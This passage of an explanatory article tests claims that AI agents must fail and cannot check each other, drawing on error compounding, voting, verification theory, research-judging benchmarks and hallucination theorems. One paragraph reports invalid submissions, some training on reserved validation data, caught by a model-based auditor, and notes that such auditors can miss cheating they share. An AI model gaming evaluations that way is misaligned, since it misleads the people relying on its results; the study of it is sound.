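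Neither of the Sikkas' reasons predicts a failure at eight disks. The token budget was 25 times what the answer needed. Working out one move takes a few steps, and even a small model performs billions of operations per token.

### How small errors add up

A more likely explanation is that models make occasional mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). The table shows how quickly this chance falls as the number of steps grows, assuming that the error rate stays constant and the model never corrects itself.

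| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no error | 8 disks | 10 disks | 20 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 8% | 0.003% | effectively 0 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 77% | 36% | effectively 0 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 97% | 90% | effectively 0 |
| 99.9999% | 693,147 | 99.97% | 99.9% | 35% |

Errors of this kind can produce a sudden collapse even if the model is no worse at any single move. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2 percent of its attempts, which corresponds to 99.3 percent accuracy per move. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. At that accuracy, R1 would solve six disks 66 percent of the time and seven disks 43 percent. It would solve nine disks, where it collapsed in the experiment, 3 percent of the time, which is less than one success in 25 attempts.

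Shojaee and colleagues doubt this explanation because R1 still failed, with only eight disks, when they made it always pick the most likely token. But this test removes only the errors that come from picking tokens at random. If the most likely token is wrong once in every 150 moves, the model will still fail. However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. It also doesn't explain the drop in effort near the collapse.

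*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured such slips on a task that needs no planning. Each model received a list of five-letter words with a number for each. In every turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without writing out any steps, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

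The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of each model's earlier answers, inserting wrong totals in some versions and correcting all the mistakes in others. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models didn't.

Written reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps without it, while R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If the error rate is constant, Claude 4 Sonnet was about 99.84 percent accurate per step and GPT-5 about 99.97 percent. That small gain in accuracy let GPT-5 complete tasks almost five times as long. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have long since replaced them.

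### Handing the moves to a program

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000 tokens. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks, so the result mostly shows that the models knew the method.

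Khan and colleagues at the drug company Pfizer tested models on River Crossing with and without tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed the puzzle with five pairs and a three-seat boat, and sometimes labeled solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When it could run Python code, it solved that puzzle and also one with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat. Its first plan for the larger puzzle was wrong, but it simulated the plan, detected the failure and switched to ferrying pair by pair. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tools but submitted an invalid solution, so tools were not enough unless the model also detected that its plan didn't work.

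Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study reasoning, and they compare a model with tools to a student who uses software in an exam on integration by hand. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, also thought the finding stood. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, he argued that even the newest reasoning models can't reason reliably about problems unlike their training data. He added that the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati had already found this weakness in OpenAI's o1. Willison was less impressed. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a post about Marcus's later answer to the critics, he compared the puzzles to the many earlier trick questions that expose failings in language models.

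Excluding tools makes sense if the question is whether models reason as people do. But the Sikkas' theorem covers agents, which normally have tools, so an agent that writes a correct program to print the moves has solved the task.

But the choice of tool matters. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 moved the disks one at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new positions. The tool didn't prevent the collapse. It kept track of the disks, but the model still had to choose every move, with a growing history of earlier moves in its prompt.

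Models can also write code that chooses the moves for them. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on problems built from circuits, where a deeper circuit requires a longer chain of steps. Without tools, both still collapsed on deep circuits. When they could write and run code, their success rate per step stayed much steadier. Several generations of models have appeared since February 2026, when the test was done, so the depth at which models fail has probably changed.

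### A million moves without an error

Going by the table of error rates, no language model should be able to solve 20 disks move by move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, nevertheless got all 1,048,575 moves right with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't a reasoning model and had no tools. An ordinary program ran the model in a loop:

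1. The program asks the model for a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the simple alternating strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no other history. The model replies with the next move and the new position.
2. The program throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both are signs of confusion. The model was wrong about once in 1,000 short replies, but about once in ten when it wrote more than 700 tokens.
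3. The program keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other. It then passes the winning position on to the next step.

Suppose the model is right with probability p, and all its errors at a given step are the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999 and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is 99.9 percent. With a lead of two, the chance would be 35 percent, and without voting it would be effectively zero. Each vote added to the required lead makes errors about 1,000 times rarer, so even a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

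Voting works this well only because each reply covers one move. If each reply were a long list of moves, two replies would rarely match exactly, and the program would have to collect enormous numbers of them before any list got ahead. With a model that is 99 percent accurate per move, asking for 1,000 moves per reply would cost about 23,000 times as much as asking for one, by Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

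The run needed at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The shortest reply in the first round of voting had 256 tokens. If every reply had been that short, the total would still be about 800 million tokens, some 12,500 times the limit in Apple's experiment. At OpenAI's prices at the time, a run of this size would cost a few thousand dollars. A few lines of ordinary code could print the same moves in seconds, but Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test whether a system of language models can carry out a very long task.

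This result is hard to reconcile with the Sikkas' claim that agents must fail at such tasks, especially since they chose this puzzle as their example. They do write elsewhere in the paper that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities", but in this case a program called a single small model over three million times. The limits on an agent of this kind are time and money. In the legend behind the puzzle, monks are moving 64 disks, which would take them about 585 billion years at one move a second.

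For the method to work, the task also has to divide into small steps, the information needed for the next step has to fit into a short prompt, and the right answer has to be more likely than any particular wrong one. Errors have to be largely independent too, because voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes almost every time.

In two runs of a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, step 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in many replies the model read one of the lists the wrong way round. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and tried to put disk 13 on it. If it had made this mistake in most of its replies, the program would have accepted the illegal move and continued from there.

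### Tasks without a ready-made plan

The million-step system also received its strategy in advance. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, says in its announcement *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that the system focuses on "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues have begun to go further with a version in which the model also proposes ways to divide a task and votes on them. This version multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got 95 percent of six-digit products right.

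Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in planning. *LEAD* (2026), which returned to the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, attributes failures on long tasks mostly to errors in execution and concludes that a model can carry out such tasks stably only if they are divided into parts. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) traces the failures to the first few decisions. The models it tested chose moves that looked good at the time and rarely recovered from an early mistake. When made to look ahead and compare whole sequences of moves, they stayed on course for longer and could recover from errors at any stage.

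River Crossing shows why looking ahead matters. In the shortest solution for three pairs and a two-seat boat, the sixth of the 11 crossings must take two people back to the starting side, although one person could row the boat. A model that judges each crossing by how many people it gets across will reject that move, and voting won't correct the error if most of the model's replies make the same misjudgement.

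## Can one language model check another's work?

A plan for River Crossing is much easier to check than to find. With three pairs, the checker only has to follow the 11 crossings and confirm that none breaks the rules. An ordinary program can do this almost instantly, and a person can do it with pencil and paper.

Sikka and Sikka nevertheless argue that having one agent check another's work "will in general not work". They assume, without proof, that if a problem takes at least n³ steps to solve, a reliable check takes at least that many too. Wayne, the critic who compared a language model to a processor, calls this assumption a "bog-standard conflation of solving time and verification time".

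The string-listing task is a counterexample even under the paper's own formula. The solver gets a prompt of about 20 tokens, but the checker's prompt also contains the solver's answer. A full list of strings of length 20 has about 21 million tokens, so with d = 3,000 the checker's budget of N² · d is about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The checker has to confirm that the list starts with all "a"s and ends with all "b"s, and that each string follows from the previous one by the usual rule, which takes tens of millions of steps. No current context window holds such a list, but the checker can work through it in pieces because it needs only two neighbouring strings at a time.

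### Checking a matrix product

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check a matrix product in 1977. Suppose one agent multiplies two n × n tables, A and B, and reports the result as C. The checker then does the following:

1. It picks a random list r of n zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, which means combining each row of B with r to get one number per row. It then multiplies A by the resulting list.
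3. It multiplies C by r and compares the two final lists. If they differ, C is wrong.

In the earlier example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent might report a table C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), then B times r is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). C times r is (22, 51), so the checker catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the checker misses the error. Only two of the four possible lists for r, (0, 1) and (1, 1), reveal it.

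A correct product always passes this check, and a wrong one fails it for at least half of all possible lists r. If an entry of C is wrong, switching the number in r that multiplies it between 0 and 1, while leaving the rest of r alone, changes the gap between the two final lists in that row. The gap can't be zero for both values, so at least one of them exposes the error.

Each round takes three multiplications of a table by a list, or 3n² multiplications of numbers. For n = 1,000, twenty rounds take 60 million, compared with a billion for the textbook product. The chance that a wrong product survives all twenty is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or slightly less than one in a million, and another twenty rounds would reduce it to less than one in a trillion. (For tables with fewer than 60 rows, it is quicker to do the textbook multiplication again.)

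Matrix multiplication is one of the Sikkas' own examples of a cubic task, so this contradicts their claim that a reliable check would need n³ steps. OpenAI's lower bound of November 2026 proves that, for large enough matrices, computing the product takes more work than checking it. Computing it exactly takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, while twenty rounds of checking take 60n². With these constants, the proven difference appears only above about 200 million rows.

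### Answers that come with evidence

Suppose a haulage firm wants to know whether any round trip through its 20 cities is shorter than 3,000 km. If the answer is yes, one such route proves it. The checker confirms that the route visits every city once and adds up 20 distances. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate. It lets a checker confirm an answer without redoing the work of finding it. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a program can check in polynomial time.

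Every problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question, which is still open even though AI settled its algebraic analogue in November 2026. If checking a certificate always took about as long as finding the answer, every problem in NP would be in P. The Sikkas' assumption therefore suggests that P = NP, but most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ.

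The haulage firm's question is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Wayne points out that NP-complete problems are the standard examples of problems that seem very hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check.

### Is this route the shortest?

The Sikkas gave their checker the harder task of deciding whether a given route is the shortest. A "no" answer has a short proof, because one shorter route refutes the claim. To confirm a "yes", the checker has to rule out every other route, and no known kind of evidence always makes this quick.

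The question of whether a given route is the shortest is coNP-complete. This means it is among the hardest questions in coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. If its "yes" answers always had such certificates too, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt that, but they can't rule it out, and a proof that the classes differ would also prove that P and NP differ. The Sikkas are therefore probably right that no fast method can confirm the shortest route in every case. A person or an ordinary program would face the same obstacle as a language model.

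A checker can always find the shortest route itself and compare its length with that of the proposed route, so checking never takes much longer than the original task. The claim in "Hallucination Stations" that checking is harder than solving therefore doesn't follow.

The Held–Karp method can find the shortest route through 20 cities in about 420 million steps, which takes less than half a second at a billion steps a second, so the check also doesn't require comparing all 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. For example, there are 362,880 ways to start in the home city, visit ten particular cities and end in a specified one of them, and the method keeps only the shortest.

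For larger problems, a certificate can show that every route has at least a certain length. One such certificate is a set of circles, one centered on each city, that don't overlap. The distance between any two cities is at least the sum of their circles' radii. A round trip enters and leaves every city, so its length is at least twice the sum of all the radii.

Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of 10 km. Circles with a radius of 5 km around each city touch but don't overlap, so every round trip is at least 2 × (5 + 5 + 5 + 5) = 40 km long. The trip around the edge of the square is 40 km, so it is the shortest. The four radii are the certificate, and the checker only has to check that none of the six pairs of circles overlap and add up a few numbers.

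The Sikkas' illustration rules out "precomputed bounds" of this kind, but specialists rely on them. In 2006, William Cook and colleagues used far more elaborate bounds to find the shortest route through 85,900 points, a problem from chip manufacturing. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. The computation took about 136 years of processor time. The team later published a certificate that a separate program can check in a small fraction of that time.

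### Why some certificates are enormous

Circles alone usually leave a gap between the bound and the length of the best known route. Rings around whole groups of cities can narrow it, because a round trip has to enter and leave each group. If a gap remains, one can split the problem into trips that use a certain road and trips that don't, and bound each case separately. These restrictions often raise the bounds. If the bounds are still too low, one splits the cases again, and the certificate has to cover every case. Forty rounds of splitting can produce a trillion cases. In practice many cases are ruled out early, but nobody can guarantee this for every map.

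Proving that a problem has a solution can take far less space than proving that it has none, as a puzzle about colouring numbers shows. The task is to colour every whole number from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to n = 7,824 but not for 7,825. A valid colouring of the first 7,824 numbers is enough to prove the first claim and fits in less than a kilobyte, while the proof of the second took up about 200 terabytes. Computers could still check that proof, and it was far shorter than a list of all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings.

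### Checking software

The Sikkas have a stronger case about software, though they don't make it in full. Their corollary mentions checking "semantic properties", meaning what a program does rather than how its text looks. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to nearly every question about a program's behaviour. A model can, in seconds, write a program that no general method could check. Rice's theorem would have supported the corollary much better than the time hierarchy theorem does.

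But a developer can choose to accept only programs that come with a reason why they work. Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers, for example, repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder from dividing it by the smaller one. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0. Each remainder is smaller than the last and none is negative, so the method has to stop. A checker can confirm this without running the program.

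Checking a design with a huge number of possible states doesn't always require an exhaustive search either. A single formula can describe many states at once. For example, "switch 1 is off" covers half the states of a circuit, however many other switches it has. By 1990, Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues could use such formulas to check designs with more than 10²⁰ states. The formulas can become too large, so the method doesn't remove the difficulty that the Sikkas describe, but the number of states is a poor guide to whether a check is possible.

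### How a weak checker can question a strong solver

A checker can also learn more by asking questions than by reading an answer. Suppose a friend claims to tell apart two wines that taste the same to you. You toss a coin to choose one, pour it in secret, and ask which it is. If your friend is right twenty times in a row, luck is a very unlikely explanation, even though you still can't taste the difference. Computer scientists call a mathematical version of this an interactive proof. The checker turns the solver's claim into claims about polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1) and asks about them at random values. Two different polynomials in x whose highest power is at most 100 can agree at no more than 100 values, so a value picked at random from a million exposes a false polynomial at least 99.99 percent of the time. In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others,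 proved that a checker with polynomial time can test any answer that a computer could work out with a polynomial amount of memory, including the claim that a route is the shortest.

However, the solver may have to do an exponential amount of work to answer the checker's questions. The method doesn't help the solver find the route, and an agent that only guessed the right route couldn't pass the test. But the method does allow the checker to be far weaker than the solver, which the Sikkas' argument about A₁ and A₂ rules out.

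### Proof checkers

A tool such as Lean can often check a model's work more reliably than another model can. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements together with their proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from a fixed set of rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and gives a + b as half of their sum. Lean then only has to confirm that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The time needed to check a proof depends on its length and detail, not on how long it took to find. Checking the AI-found proofs of 2026 has therefore been much less work than finding them.

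Levy's article in Wired used the startup Harmonic as its example of this approach. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, writes its output in Lean so that the kernel can check it. If the model invents a step that doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof and the system can try again. The language model is still just as prone to mistakes, but Lean catches those in the proof before they reach the user.

Lean can also check software, provided that someone states precisely what the software should do, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. A language model can help write specifications,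 but Lean can't check whether they capture what the user wanted, so somebody has to do that separately.

### Judging work that has no formal test

Nobody can write a specification for a research proposal worth pursuing, so a checker has to use judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well language models can judge proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The model being tested has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

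The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. The other models did about as well as a coin toss, and the lowest scored around 41 percent. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77 percent, based on how often the scores of researchers outside the original discussion favoured the same proposal. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from guessing.

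Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

The Sikkas' theory doesn't explain these results. Comparing two short proposals isn't known to require cubic or exponential time. Baig and colleagues also tried five models with different amounts of reasoning, and only Fable 5 consistently improved with more, going from 48 percent at its lowest setting to 60 percent at its highest.

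Some failures came from biases that have little to do with difficulty. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, the models' probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points. Models also focused too much on the question that a proposal was written to answer, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points.

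Fable 5 did better on the other 74 pairs, where the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues report 69 percent for these, or about 51 pairs. If that figure comes from the same setup as the overall 60 percent, Fable 5 got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right, so it systematically chose the proposal the researcher liked less. They think this suggests future models could close the gap with people.

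The human judgments used as the standard are also inconsistent. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53 percent of comparisons. Agreement reached 68 percent for judgments made with strong confidence after a discussion, and 77 percent only when Baig and colleagues also limited the comparisons to pairs with a large difference in score. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave people about 10 minutes per proposal, and that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The 10-minute figure matches the timetable, which gave each researcher 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. The test may therefore underestimate what careful reviewers, human or model, can do.

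Models do much better when they can try out an idea and measure the result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The participants could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The best human experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95 percent confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments isn't the same skill as judging proposals, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick, measurable feedback, so a model could see when its judgment was wrong.

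### Do models miss the same errors?

Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model as a checker, with a much better-defined task than the judges in TASTE had. An auditor based on Opus 5.5 read the full record of each run, including transcripts and logs, to find submissions that broke the rules. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on data that the rules reserved for validation. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed every flagged case by hand before discarding it.

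Checking the flagged cases catches false alarms but doesn't reveal cheating that the auditor missed. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5 itself, perhaps because the model followed the rules. But if the model didn't recognize some kinds of cheating as cheating, the auditor would probably have missed them too.

Using a different model for the check may help less than expected, because different models can make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two random wrong answers to a four-choice question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate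 models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. All of these models are now old, and the figure may differ for current ones.

Agents are much worse at checking each other when their errors overlap. Suppose a model gets one task in ten wrong. If a second model catches nine out of ten of those errors, one wrong answer in a hundred gets through. If the second model instead makes the same mistake in half of the cases where the first is wrong, at least five in a hundred get through, and a third model that makes the same mistakes won't catch them either.

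## Is hallucination unavoidable for other reasons?

Language models also make false statements in response to questions that take almost no computation to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

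Most people use "hallucination" to mean a confident false statement. The Sikkas' limit can't explain an error such as a wrong date, because recalling a date takes little computation and even a small model performs billions of operations per token. Researchers have proved other theorems about false statements, but people often cite them all as if they were one finding. Wired and Futurism both cited the OpenAI paper alongside "Hallucination Stations". Illinois Tech's library guide for students, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, calls hallucinations "inevitable" and lists the OpenAI paper among its references, although Kalai and colleagues argue in that paper that they are not.

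### A truth that contradicts every model

The broadest theorem is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper treats a language model as any program that always produces an answer, and the truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates if it still gets at least one question wrong, however much training data it has seen. The proof is a diagonal argument, like that of the time hierarchy theorem. It numbers all the models, counting each stage of a model's training separately, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as some answer other than model 1's, the correct answer to question 2 as some answer other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once.

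Xu and colleagues also show that each model makes infinitely many errors. They define the correct answer to question n so that it differs from the answers given by models 1 through n, so model 5 is wrong about question 5 and every later question.

The weakness is that Xu and colleagues define the correct answers to contradict the models. If question 1 is "What is the capital of France?" and model 1 replies "Paris", then in this invented world the capital of France is not Paris. The theorem shows that no training method can learn the truth in every conceivable world, but not that every model must be wrong about the real one. Some program gets everything right even in the invented world, because a computer can follow the rule that defines the correct answers. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one, but this doesn't show that models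 must fail on questions people actually ask. They also accept that the theorem doesn't apply to a model with outside help such as a database, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

Even infinitely many errors can be rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong about infinitely many others, but users will see an error less than once per million questions asked. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough good training data can always make the probability of an error as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are.

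Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises its training examples. These examples must be correct and resemble the questions users will ask. For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples, so the proof doesn't offer a practical remedy. Without any assumptions about language, no other method does much better in the worst case. They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. They count computational complexity among the possible faults of an algorithm, so their result doesn't contradict the Sikkas.

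*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies error rates in a game. An opponent secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm has to produce a string from the same language that the opponent hasn't yet revealed. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that some algorithm makes only finitely many errors if the languages in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

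For collections with too many languages to number, Panigrahi and colleagues found that any error rate can be the lowest possible, depending on the collection. Another collection forces infinitely many errors but still allows an error rate of zero. For example, an algorithm that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in the first million steps, or 0.1 percent, and the share keeps falling. In the worst collection, the opponent can prevent the algorithm from ever producing a correct string. But one can number all the languages that a computer program can recognise, so these bad cases require languages that no program can recognise. The algorithm also has to produce a string at every step, so it can't decline to answer.

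### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often calibrated language models make false statements. A language model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match, on average, how often those statements occur in real text. In the same way, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain.

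Suppose a model learns from a million documents, each of which reports what somebody had for lunch, and 200,000 of these lunches appear in only one document. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this means that about 20 percent of the lunches in further documents will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to lunches it has never seen. It can't tell which of those are real, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to false statements. With 99 percent confidence, the bound for n documents is:

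hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If the model is perfectly calibrated and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the hallucination rate is at least 20 − 0 − 0.03 − 0.7, or about 19.3 percent.

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from the rest of the data. This version also assumes that all unseen arbitrary facts are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that follow rules, such as 572 being less than 120,523. The Sikkas' examples, matrix products and shortest routes, also follow rules, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also doesn't explain invented book titles, because most real titles appear many times in the training data.

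"Fact" also has an unusual meaning here. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that in the framework, a statement is true only if the source of the documents contains it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

### Producing statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues extended this theorem to questions with prompts and to errors of every kind. They compare writing a valid answer with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Their test consists half of valid answers and half of random wrong ones. Any language model can take it: an answer counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. They proved that:

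error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something wrong, the misclassification rate is the share of the test it gets wrong, and δ measures its miscalibration at the threshold.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below that, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50 percent. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364 − 0, or 99.73 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.73 percent.

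Pretraining, a model's initial training on large amounts of text, tends to keep δ small. If the model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the answers above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training should already have made that correction. The resulting base model predicts text well and therefore also makes things up. This argument doesn't depend on the model being a transformer or writing one token at a time.

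The formula also covers errors that are not caused by missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as individual letters. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D, so working in written steps removed this error.

Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate, they describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The system never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, since ordinary text contains much more than a few known answers.

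### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it more helpful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist after this stage because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" has none. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

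OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it was wrong almost three times as often. If the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51.

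Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to include such penalties and to state them in the instructions. For example, a test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90 percent confident, because a mistake costs 9 points. If the model is 80 percent confident, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline. At 95 percent, the expected score is half a point, so it should answer. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the need for this change, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

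*Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows mathematically that guessing is the best strategy on an ordinary test, but it doesn't show how strongly such tests shape the models that companies release. In a talk with the same title, Vempala (2025) went further and blamed later training for destroying the calibration that base models have. A model needs some measure of its own confidence to decline the right questions.

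OpenAI's post says that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, but also that hallucinations are not inevitable. These claims are compatible because some questions can't be answered, whatever the model's size or reasoning ability, and a model can decline to answer them. A model that answers 70 percent of questions correctly and replies "I don't know" to the rest has 70 percent accuracy and no hallucinations. Recognizing when to decline can be easier for a weaker model. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no knowledge of the language can simply say so, while one with a little knowledge has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

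Declining to answer makes a model less useful. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but nobody would use it. Kalai and colleagues also cite theorems showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Under the Sikkas' definition, declining doesn't avoid hallucination at all, because even an honest "I don't know" counts as one.

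### False answers to hard computations

Two of these papers contain arguments close to the Sikkas'. Xu and colleagues list problems that they expect models to get wrong because existing models run in polynomial time. One is to list every string of a given length made from two characters, which is almost the same as the Sikkas' first example. Another is to decide whether statements about adding and comparing whole numbers are true, which provably takes more than exponential time in the worst case. These examples support the claim that models fail on large enough exponential tasks. But matrix multiplication and shortest paths can be solved in n³ time, which is polynomial, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

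Kalai and colleagues use encryption as their example. If a base model without the key can't break the code, it can't distinguish the right message from a random one, so it also fails the test of judging answers. By their formula, a calibrated model asked to decrypt the message will then almost always give a false decryption. This comes closest to what the Sikkas wanted to prove, because a computational limit leads to a confident false statement. However, it assumes that the encryption is secure, which nobody has proved for the codes in everyday use. The model could also validly reply "I don't know."

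### How often current models make things up

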